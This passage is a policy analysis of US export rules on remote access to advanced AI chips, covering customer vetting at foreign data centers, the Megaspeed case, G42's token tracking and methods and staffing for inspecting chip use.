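Finally, the operator keeps the file and repeats the checks. If a customer switches from a permitted use to a prohibited one, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license, even if the chips stay in the same rack and their current owner did not import them. A customer that was independent when first checked may have a Chinese parent six months later. The license for the site could require a new check every year, and another whenever a customer changes owners or asks for much more computing power. If a customer changes what it does without telling anyone, the operator can find out only by monitoring use.

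### When many customers stay below the threshold

Suppose 157 unrelated Chinese companies each rent 222 chips. Together they would have 34,854 chips, nearly all of those at the site, but no company would exceed 12,000,000 TPP. The older control might not apply either, because no company would have more than half of the computing power.

The rule is unclear on whether operators must count separate restricted customers together toward the threshold, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The threshold covers access for "companies" in the plural, which suggests a combined total, and that reading fits the rule's purpose much better. Katten, however, describes the threshold as applying to "a" restricted company and advises operators to track computing for each customer group.

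One reading of the rule allows restricted companies a total of 222 chips at the 35,000-chip site, and the other allows them nearly all of the chips. BIS should settle this before anything else in the rule. Until it does, a cautious operator would count all restricted customers together, and the site's license should explicitly require this.

Even a combined total would not catch a company that rents 200 chips from each of ten unrelated data center operators, because each operator would see a customer below the threshold. Training one model on 2,000 scattered chips is harder than training it on 2,000 in one building, but the company could easily run ten smaller jobs. Only a supplier government that collected customer reports from all ten operators could add up the rentals.

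The threshold also measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, but apparently not how long the customer uses it. A restricted company that rents 2,000 GB300s for one day a month exceeds the threshold with 48,000 chip-hours, while one that runs 222 all month stays within it with about 162,000. Operators should record both peak computing power and total chip-hours, since the total is a better guide to how large a model a customer could train.

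### What the chip seller has to find out

The rule puts the duty to ask on the seller as well as the data center. A seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the center will exceed the threshold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. A seller with good reason to suspect a prohibited use therefore cannot protect itself by not asking.

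To show that it does not know of a prohibited use, the seller must collect information about how the data center checks its own customers and be able to give it to BIS. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or get a license before shipping anything.

This is probably the most useful part of the rule for verification, because an operator that says nothing about its customers can have its next delivery delayed. The Gulf companies' public pledges carry no such penalty.

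The presumption covers operators that don't disclose their customers, but it does much less about operators that lie about them. If an operator gives the seller a plausible but false account of its customers, the seller may have no knowledge of a violation and can ship without a license. The operator has still broken the rule, which binds whoever possesses the chips. But US prosecutors may find it hard to act against a company with no American assets, so the main penalty would be the loss of future chips. That is a serious threat to G42 or Humain while they are still expanding.

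Sellers that ship without a license must also tell the buyer in writing that it will need permission from BIS if it later serves restricted companies above the threshold, so the buyer can't easily claim it didn't know. This requirement applies to G42 too, because its temporary exemption under the July 2026 rule for the UAE does not override the data center controls.

### Existing customers and recommendation systems

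Some data centers already had large Chinese customers when the rule took effect. To keep serving them, the data centers must have a license, not just a pending application, within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. Those that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions".

The duty applies to centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term BIS did not define. WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12,000,000 TPP. BIS also has not said what happens to an operator that applies in December and is still waiting in late February. If BIS is slow, an operator may have to choose between breaking a contract with its customer and risking its supply of chips.

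BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to rank or suggest products and posts. A data center may provide any amount of computing power for these, as long as the customer uses it for nothing else and the supplier sends BIS a report with the customer's name, the amount of computing power and a description of the checks. The exception does not cover a system that also generates text, images or software. Katten found that the rule's explanatory part conflicts with this exception, because it lets operators serving recommender systems continue for only 90 days before they need a license.

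Customer vetting is weak evidence that a customer uses its chips "exclusively" for recommendations, as this exception requires. Vetting can confirm that the customer runs a shopping site and needs a recommender system, but the same chips can train a language model overnight, and corporate records don't show which workloads the chips run.

### Five more countries and Malaysia's disclosures

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. When reviewing an application, BIS will take into account how well the country controls its own exports and how closely it cooperates on enforcement.

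Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports to BIS every month. According to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026), each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due on the first business day of the following month. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American company in Malaysia still has to count its restricted customers.

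In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister described the country's own plan to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures will show the ministry roughly how much computing power a building has. As reported so far, the plan does not require data centers to name the companies that use that computing power.

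License applications and monthly reports should soon give BIS a record of nearly every lawful new delivery to Malaysia. The trade minister asked Washington for this information on December 1. If BIS shared it, the ministry could compare the deliveries with the data centers' declarations, and a discrepancy would mean either that chips were missing or that the records were wrong. But neither government would yet have a list of the companies renting the chips.

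BIS has given host governments a reason to help by saying it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. Possible penalties include import restrictions, tighter licensing of chips and a downgrade of the country's export-control status. A host government that promised to make its companies vet their customers could therefore face penalties for failing to do so, even if the promise was not binding.

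### Megaspeed and the problem of intermediaries

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 Nvidia chips unaccounted for, is the best-known case of a buyer between the chip seller and the final users. The case is easy to misread because it combines several suspicions.

The strongest evidence is the gap between the number of chips Megaspeed reportedly imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites. Even if the reported figures are right, the gap does not show where the other chips went or that anyone broke the law.

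The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed. It also says the US government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of restricted firms. Neither a resignation nor a proposed listing proves that Megaspeed diverted chips or served forbidden customers. Even a proven link to a spy would not by itself show that China owned or controlled the company.

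A seller that wanted to vet Megaspeed would have to find out who controls the company, where its chips are, and who rents them. A complete inventory would show only where the chips are. Even if every missing chip were found in Megaspeed's racks, the seller would still not know whose models the chips had been training.

Before November 2026, chips bound for Singapore generally needed no license. A seller had to confirm that the buyer had no Chinese parent, but could often ship without an official looking at the buyer's own customers. Today Megaspeed would need a license for new chips unless it had an American parent, and its suppliers would have to obtain the checks it runs on its customers. Those checks would reveal careless procedures at an honest intermediary. But if the intermediary is a front, the people who control it also write its customer files and will make sure they look sound.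 A seller therefore has to check the intermediary's ownership and finances using outside sources before giving any weight to what it says about its customers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may not have the legal authority for everything in the rule. Congress gave it power over exports of goods, software and technology, and renting out a chip does not obviously export any of these. BIS therefore regulates the hardware. It argues that a data center that starts serving the wrong customers has changed the use of its chips, and that this change counts as a transfer.

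The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law by November 18, according to WilmerHale. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

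BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. An operator that challenged the rule in court would surely cite the lobbying, along with the agency's advice from 2009 and 2014. The claim that large rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023 looks especially vulnerable to that argument.

A supplier government can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the same duties into an individual license or contract. If the operator of the 35,000-chip site agrees to vet its customers as a condition of receiving the chips, the duty no longer depends entirely on how a court reads the general rule.

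### Cost, privacy and lost business

Vetting will be expensive for companies with long chains of customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centers may have to amend their contracts with customers, and that those customers may have to amend contracts with their own clients. But an operator can investigate large customers more closely than small ones. At most 157 customers can each rent 222 or more of the site's chips at the same time, so the operator can review each of them in detail. It should also quickly check the identity and ownership of smaller customers, mainly to find related companies that together rent enough chips to count as a large customer.

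Customers have a legitimate interest in privacy. A drug company that has rented 500 chips for a new project may not want a server builder that also deals with its competitors to find out. A government ministry may object even more strongly. The rule offers little protection, because BIS treats a data center that cannot provide information the same as one that refuses, even if a local privacy law is the reason. A host government that promises customer vetting should make sure its law lets operators disclose the results.

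An outside auditor could reduce the conflict. The auditor would see the names and contracts, and the seller would receive only a signed statement of how many restricted customers the site has, how much computing power they use in total and how the auditor checked. BIS would keep the right to see the full file. It is unclear whether BIS would accept such a statement as "sufficient information", but companies can ask it to during the comment period, which runs into January 2027.

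Operators will also lose some customers. Chinese companies may prefer a data center with looser vetting, and other customers may leave because of the paperwork. The loss could be severe for a Malaysian company that built its business on Chinese demand, although the rule lets restricted companies use up to 12,000,000 TPP without a license and BIS can approve more. A Gulf site would lose less business if American cloud companies rent most of its chips, as planned under the US-UAE framework. Some of the lost business is what the supplier government wants to prevent.

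The most serious doubt is whether the operator is honest and skilled enough to vet its customers. It writes the questions, judges the answers and earns money from every customer it accepts. An operator owned by the host state may also be under pressure to accept customers the state favors. The supplier government can check registry entries and bank records itself, but these will not expose a nominee, a person who secretly holds shares for someone else.

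The supplier government could learn more by setting up front companies, each with a concealed Chinese parent, and having them try to rent chips. An operator that misses three in ten such fronts on average would have only about a 3 percent chance of catching ten in a row. Ten straight catches would therefore be good evidence that an operator's vetting works against fronts of that quality, though a foreign intelligence service could probably build better ones.

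## Monitoring what the chips are used for

If a drug company with no restricted owners rented 500 of the site's chips to design medicines, then let a partner train a language model on them at night, its customer file would still be accurate.

A monitor would want to know who ran each job, how many chip-hours it took, whether it trained a model or served one, and whether the license allowed its purpose. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, by processing large amounts of data. Serving, also called inference, uses a finished model to answer requests. The difference matters because a restricted company that trains a model at the site can copy the weights and keep using them elsewhere after the rental ends.

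The operator's records can show who ran a job and how large it was. Physical measurements can often distinguish training from serving, but no method directly measures what a job is for.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and scheduler records | Customer, number of chips, start and end of each job | Operator | The operator can omit a job or record it under another name |
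| Power draw | Whether chips are busy, and often whether they are training | Whoever owns the meter | Very different amounts of computing can use the same energy |
| Network traffic | How much data enters and leaves, and when | Operator, unless inspectors own the equipment on the cables | Encryption hides the content, and permitted traffic can carry hidden data |
| Chip counters | Load, memory use, power and temperature, second by second | Operator's software | The operator can replay old readings |
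| Attested logs | Which code and data a job used, signed with a key in the hardware | Chipmaker and the maker of the logging software | The log may omit jobs that ran outside the logging software |

The scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to chips. Its records are the cheapest evidence to collect and, if the operator is honest, probably the most useful. An auditor can compare them with customers' invoices, which makes it harder to hide a paying customer. But there is no invoice if the operator secretly uses the chips itself or lends them to its own government.

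Attested logs are harder to falsify. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025) describes a product from the startup EQTYLab that signs a record of the data and code a job used, where the job ran and who ran it. Morrison, who works for the company, said the product requires 10 percent more computing. Such a log is good evidence about the jobs it lists, but it doesn't show that the chips ran nothing else.

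### Accounting for 307 million chip-hours

The operator should be able to assign each of the site's 307 million chip-hours a year to a customer's job, one of its own jobs, testing, repair or idle time. If it cannot account for 1 percent of them, about 3.1 million chip-hours, the gap is big enough to hide the entire training run of V3, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips to train V3, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026).

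This comparison overstates the chip-hours needed, because the H800 is a weakened H100, and a GB300 has at least 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. On the site's chips, the same training would take at most about 1.1 million chip-hours, or 0.36 percent of the year's supply, which is equivalent to 127 chips running all year. V3 is far from the best model available today, but a restricted company could also use those hours to improve a newer model whose weights are public.

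The accounts therefore need to be accurate to well under 1 percent. The model license allows 0.1 percent of the chips, or 35, to be missing. The same limit for chip-hours would leave 307,000 unexplained, a little over a quarter of what V3 would need.

Operators already measure use closely to bill for it, but hours that nobody pays for are harder to check. If the chips were idle or under repair for 10 percent of the year, an illustrative figure, about 31 million chip-hours would have no invoice. An operator could hide a training run the size of V3's by mislabeling less than 4 percent of those hours. Inspectors should therefore check idle time as carefully as paid time, for example with their own power meter on each rack.

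Even perfect records of chip-hours could miss some computing. A customer that serves a model rarely uses all of a chip's capacity, and a second job can run on the spare capacity. The records would still show one customer and one chip-hour. Finding the second job requires evidence of what the chip is doing.

### Telling training from other work

Each training step has three parts. The model processes data in the forward pass, the backward pass works out how to adjust the weights, and the update adjusts them. Serving a trained model needs only the forward pass. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power, roughly once a second.

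In 2026, researchers tested several ways of detecting these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200. Both teams trained software on labeled examples of AI training and other work.

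*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a probe on an H200, but gave the software only recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of an entire data center.

| Study | Setting | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise | What the operator can do |
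|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters on nine chip models | 98.2% of workloads classified correctly | 43–87% | Disguise jobs, but not falsify the counters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Outside probe on one chip | 97% classified correctly | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Disguise jobs, but not touch the probe |
| Kimpson | Outside probe on one chip, 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of five-second windows with training flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected | Disguise jobs, but not touch the probe |
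| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | At least 96% of five-minute windows with training detected | 27% of windows, but 87% of runs within a day | Disguise jobs, but not touch the meter |

None of these studies relies on the operator to describe its jobs honestly, but the counters require more trust in the operator than the outside sensors do. A customer that rents chips usually cannot alter the readings the operator collects, but the operator can alter them unless the hardware prevents it. G42 could therefore use the counters effectively to monitor its customers, but they are a poor way for Washington to monitor G42.

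The disguise that best evaded the probe and the counters mixed a small amount of training into a large amount of genuine serving. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of added weights and leaves a fainter trace. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98 percent by also looking for the brief dip in power during each update. Their four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. At 69 percent, a hidden run would need more than three times as many chip-hours, which would make it easier to find in the accounts.

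False alarms would be a serious problem at this scale. Rahman and Tajdari's method wrongly flagged about 3 percent of non-training work as training. If all 35,000 chips were only serving models, that rate would flag more than 1,000 of them at any moment. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, equivalent to about 4,000 an hour across the site. One alarm is too few to establish the rate, but even a hundredth of that rate, about 40 alarms an hour, would keep inspectors busy. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raise alarms together, because a large training run uses many chips in step, but they would then miss small jobs.

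Kimpson's method also depends on clean recordings of permitted work, which inspectors make on the operator's own chips. In one test, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training after 90 seconds of training was added to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. The monitor still caught ordinary training and raised no extra false alarms, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors could make the recordings on their own chips instead, if the patterns carry over from one chip to another.

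Both probe experiments used a version of the H200 that plugs into a server as a card and has its own power cable. Nvidia mounts the site's GB300s on shared boards, so inspectors would need to find another place to measure and repeat the tests there.

A meter for the whole site is much easier to install, and it needs only two readings a second. In the simulation, most attempts to disguise training from it failed. The best one hid the regular rhythm by varying the amount of data in each training step. In a small-scale test, this method required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. The meter cannot distinguish training from other software with a similar rhythm.

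The bigger limitation for the 35,000-chip site is that the simulation tested only hidden runs that took up a large share of the computing load, normally 90 percent and never less than 20 percent. A run on 350 of the site's chips would account for about 1 percent, so there is no reason to expect a single meter for the whole site to detect it. A meter on each of the 486 racks would have a better chance, because 350 chips fill about five racks. Inspectors would also need to know which racks are approved for training, since many honest customers will be training models too.

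### How much computing a power meter can miss

A meter is much worse at measuring the amount of computing than at recognizing its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an operator could run without the total energy looking suspicious. In simplified form, their limit is:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in energy for overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

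The energy needed for one operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and where the chip stores them. Suppose a declared job alone could use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy. The operator can run it using 80 units and use the other 20 for hidden work, and the meter will still show a plausible total. Overhead, such as cooling and the power idle chips draw, gives the operator more room to hide work. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

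Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia's A100, an older chip, and found that in the worst case a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. The 116 percent figure is an upper limit that assumes every uncertainty favors the cheater, but a schedule designed to cheat the meter could still hide work equal to at least 41 percent of declared capacity.

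Under the tightest restrictions considered, which included re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. At the 35,000-chip site, that would be about 18 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 16 runs the size of V3. Power readings are therefore too imprecise to enforce accounts accurate to 0.1 percent. They should work better for confirming that a supposedly idle rack is idle, because there is no declared work to mask undeclared use.

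### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can also ask the operator what job the chips ran, then repeat part of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023, in which chips would log their activity during training for inspectors to check later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) requires that running the declared job produces the claimed result, and that it is impractical to produce a convincing declaration without doing the work.

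The repeated job will seldom match the original exactly, because computers round numbers and the result can change slightly with the order in which a chip adds them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, even though it was set to choose the most likely word each time. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two full training runs with different random starting points will produce different, equally valid models. But a few training steps from a recorded starting point can be repeated with only rounding differences.

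*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on training that a customer outsources to a company it does not trust. The company saves the state of the model at intervals and commits to those records before it learns which intervals will be checked. The checkers repeat those intervals and test whether the gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, differ from the company's by more than the small amount expected between honest runs on different chips.

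The method caught all the shortcuts and manipulations tested, including training at lower precision and skipping some of the data. Under fixed training settings, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest intervals. It increased the computing required by 14.3 percent. The method does not rely on the company being honest, but the company has to keep the records and hand over the data for any interval under review. That data does not stay private in a dispute.

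To check models that serve customers, Karvonen and colleagues have the inspector use the operator's random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. More than 98 percent of the inspector's tokens then match the operator's. The method could detect within 300 tokens that an operator had substituted a compressed version of the model. The inspector needs a trusted copy of the model but can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

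Some methods that need less computation compare only the model's internal calculations for a given text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that an operator could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and pass such a check. Passing would show that the model could process the text, but not that it wrote it.

Re-running a sample of declared jobs can expose a false declaration, but not a secret job that the operator left out. To detect such jobs, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting equipment on every cable into and out of the data center to record a fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor later picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data and show which declared job it belongs to. If 0.1 percent of the records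 are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

The operator could still run a secret job, but would have trouble getting the results out. Nobody has yet tested this design at a working site, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design also requires guards to stop anyone from carrying out a storage drive or bringing in a hidden transmitter.

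### G42's plan for token-level tracking

G42 announced the plan in February 2026 and said that token-level tracking would give more assurance about the integrity, origin and authorized use of AI work. In the announcement, G42 did not explain what the system would record about each token, who would sign the record, or how an outsider would check it.

A well-designed logging system could record the customer, model and time of every request, the number of tokens read and written, and a fingerprint of the text. Digital signatures would make the record hard to change later. An auditor could re-run randomly chosen requests and check whether the number of tokens was plausible for the chip-hours used. If it was only half of what was expected, the operator would have to explain what else the chips were doing.

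The system would cover only jobs that use tokens and pass through G42's software. A customer that rents whole servers can run its own programs, and G42 would see no tokens unless the customer had to install tracking software. Scientific simulations do not use tokens. Cryptography can protect a record from alteration, but it cannot reveal a job that the operator never recorded.

Tokens may also account for little of the site's work. Core42's main platform for serving models processes well over 100 billion tokens a week, according to WAM's *New Core42 Whitepaper examines how enterprises can control economics of production AI* (2026). If each chip handled only 1,000 tokens a second, a cautious assumption for a GB300, 100 billion tokens would take about 28,000 chip-hours. The 35,000-chip site supplies 5.9 million chip-hours a week, so at that volume, tracking every token on the platform would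 cover about half of one percent of the site's capacity.

WAM also reports that the platform offers "zero logging of customer data." G42 could count tokens without breaking that promise if it stored no text. But auditors need the text to re-run a request, so either the customer would have to keep it or G42 would have to make an exception.

There is no known public evidence that the tracking works or is running. In July 2026, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said, "We are still going to implement what we designed" (The National, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). He was referring to the Regulated Technology Environment more broadly and gave no date for token tracking.

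Alvarez & Marsal describes G42's new framework as already operating and credits it with two AI models, Jais 2 and Med42. But G42 and its partners had announced both models before G42 unveiled the framework, so neither shows whether the tracking works. The firm discloses that its team helped design the Regulated Technology Environment while at another company.

In February, the US official Jacob Helberg praised the plan and said it could give American policymakers "total transparency," Combs reported. That is a lot to expect from a system with no published design. G42 could make the claim testable by publishing the format of its records and letting outside researchers try to run a job without the system detecting it.

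### Customers' secrets and local law

The most informative checks require the most sensitive information. To re-run a training job, an inspector needs the code, the data and the saved weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the need for access to code a major downside, because a government may consider this information one of its most closely guarded secrets. Alvarez & Marsal say verifying end use is "only partially solved," partly because reading inputs and outputs conflicts with customer confidentiality, European privacy law and Gulf rules on keeping data in the country.

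G42's "Digital Embassies" program has made the conflict harder to resolve. It lets foreign governments keep full legal authority over their data and systems wherever G42 hosts them, according to Computer Weekly's *G42 introduces Digital Embassies framework for sovereign AI*. If another country's health ministry ran a job in Abu Dhabi, an American monitor might need that country's permission as well as G42's and the UAE's.

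With confidential computing, the chip keeps a customer's code and data in a protected area that the operator's staff cannot read, and signs a statement identifying the code. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 science brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes how two parties could agree on a program, each supply private data and learn only the result. A customer and an inspector could use this to re-run a sample of the customer's computation and reveal only whether the results matched.

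The technology can also make monitoring harder, because an operator that cannot see a customer's work cannot tell whether it breaks the license. To make monitoring possible, the customer would have to agree to run a small program in the protected area that reports only agreed facts, such as the number of chip-hours and the type of job. Alvarez & Marsal say that the company providing the chips remains responsible for access and use even when it cannot read the data.

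The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the protection would hold against every government, and at a state-backed site the host government has easy physical access to the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that confidential computing did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would support this. GB300s may therefore no longer have this limit, but an operator should demonstrate the feature on a large job before a license depends on it.

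A reasonable compromise would be to collect power readings, chip counters and job sizes for every customer, since none of these reveals the content of the work. A competitor could still use them to tell when a company was training a large model. Inspectors would ask to re-run a job only if it was very large or the measurements conflicted with its description. Customers would agree to these terms in their contracts before renting chips, though a government that refused could still rent a small number.

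### When a forbidden purpose looks ordinary

Training and serving a model leave different physical traces because they involve different calculations, but a permitted use and a forbidden one may involve exactly the same calculations. A model that summarizes intercepted messages for an intelligence agency uses the chips in much the same way as one that summarizes complaints for an airline. A probe would probably classify both a nuclear weapons simulation and a climate model as scientific computing.

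The November 2026 rule's exception for recommendation systems has the same problem. Recommendation systems also need training, so detecting training on the chips does not prove a breach. Re-running a sample could show what kind of model the customer was training, but not always what the customer planned to do with it.

Even reading the content may not reveal what the chips are being used for. A request to improve a protein's stability could come from someone designing a medicine or a toxin. Alvarez & Marsal warn of "vicarious use," in which an approved customer provides a service to someone else, whose purpose the operator never learns. They also regard AI agents as an unsolved problem, because one instruction can set off a long chain of actions across several systems, and a monitor at the data center may see only a few of those actions.

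A license should set measurable terms wherever possible. An inspector can check "no training job above 100,000 chip-hours without prior approval" more easily than "no military use." A customer could split a large job into smaller ones, so the operator would have to add up related jobs over several months.

When measurements can't show what chips are being used for, the operator can require approval of each project before it starts. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia does this for its Shaheen III supercomputer, according to Alvarez & Marsal, the project's security consultant. The university adapted a research review committee, which dates from 2009, to screen projects for uses that its US export license forbids. Reviewers who understand the research can ask why a project needs a particular model or dataset and compare the results with the proposal. The 35,000-chip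 site could do the same for customers that rent hundreds of chips, but not for everyone who sends a question to a model those customers run.

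## Who inspects, and with what access

The reviewers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) can question a researcher closely because they work at the same university, but they may find it awkward to turn a colleague down. Similarly, the candidates who could most easily enter the 35,000-chip site to inspect it tend to have the most to lose if they find something wrong.

| Inspector | What it can enter and read | Whom it answers to | Why it might look away |
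|---|---|---|---|
| US export control officer | The site and its records, if the host and operator agree | BIS | A breach would strain relations with a partner and embarrass the officials who approved the sale |
| Host's regulator | Whatever national law allows, without the operator's consent | The host government | The same government may own the operator |
| Chipmaker | Signed replies from its chips, and the building if the sales contract allows visits | Its shareholders, and BIS under the export rules | The operator is a large customer |
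| Private firm paid by the operator | Whatever its contract and the license provide | The operator, and BIS if BIS has to approve the firm | It wants to keep the contract |
| International body | Whatever its member governments agree to | Its member governments | Powerful members can block an inspection or a finding |

### Why an American officer needs permission

Under international law, a government cannot use its police powers in another country without that country's consent, so an American search warrant has no force in Abu Dhabi. US law still applies to the chips after export, so the US government can punish a company for misusing them, but it cannot force the company to let inspectors in. BIS's officers abroad work from embassies and consulates, and their diplomatic status gives them no right to enter private property.

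The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check works. A BIS specialist picks a shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges a date with the embassy and the host government, visits the site and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the goods are there and the company is using them properly. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused entry. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 94 ended as "unverified."

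After a refusal, BIS can add the company to its public Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for cases in which a government blocks a check. It would start moving the company onto the Unverified List after 60 days, and onto the Entity List after another 60. The number of shipments to China and Hong Kong that BIS selected for checks rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The deadlines probably helped, but they were not the only cause, because China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter. An operator in the Gulf that wants more chips has the same reason to let inspectors in, since being listed would make the chips harder to buy.

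### How many inspectors BIS has

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of all the checks, or roughly 1,600. They had done just over 1,400 the year before, according to a House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki.

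| BIS enforcement unit | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

These figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony in which the head of BIS told Congress that the unit's resources were "spread too thin." Congress may not grant the whole request. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million for BIS as a whole (Axios, 2025), and Congress provided $235 million, according to Torres Trade Law.

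There is no known official count of large AI sites abroad, but the inspection workload can be roughly estimated. By Epoch AI's figures, the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 would fill about 250 sites as large as the example, and it has grown since. Much of this capacity is in the United States. If 60 such sites are in countries where BIS wants to inspect, and two officers spend a week at each site twice a year, the inspections would take 240 weeks of work a year, or about five officers working full time.

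BIS could therefore inspect the largest sites with its present staff if it made them a priority. Smaller sites would be harder to cover. If the same chips were in buildings of 2,000 each, there would be 1,050 buildings, and visiting each twice a year would require more checks than BIS now does for all goods combined. The visits would not be much shorter, because an inspector would have to check about 280 chips at a 2,000-chip site to detect a 1 percent loss, nearly as many as at the large one.

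BIS also has trouble tracking the checks it orders. In a June 2026 report on China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General examined 642 checks that BIS had selected over five years and found 99 still open in BIS's case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and staff had not closed the other 76 on time. The system cannot send reminders, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. As a result, BIS had not put Chinese companies on its internal watch list after 13 unsatisfactory checks.

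Records were often incomplete too. For its report on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the case system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of them. For seven, they could not find even the officer's report of the visit. At the 35,000-chip site, an inspector needs the serial numbers from the last visit to tell whether a missing chip is a new loss. If BIS loses that list, the next inspector has to start a new one.

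The auditors asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that the number depends on changing priorities and on where its officers can get access, and that a target would encourage them to rush. These objections are reasonable for a worldwide quota but weaker for a fixed schedule of checks at a few dozen large AI sites, where BIS could negotiate access before the chips arrive.

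BIS has its own reason to be lenient with Gulf operators. Its annual report lists the technology agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the year's achievements, so a serious breach would reflect badly on BIS as well as the operator.

### The host's regulator and the chipmaker

The host country's regulator can enter a site without a diplomatic negotiation. It can also demand bank records, question staff and seize equipment, if national law allows. But in the UAE it would have to investigate a company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. The UAE's armed forces can also import advanced chips, so a civilian regulator might have to inspect its own country's military.

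The November 2026 rule on remote access gives host governments some reason to be strict. Besides the penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, BIS may put the foreigners involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But a government can avoid these penalties by hiding evasion as well as by preventing it. A host regulator's report that it found no violations is therefore weak evidence on its own, though the regulator's help in getting other inspectors into the building is very valuable.

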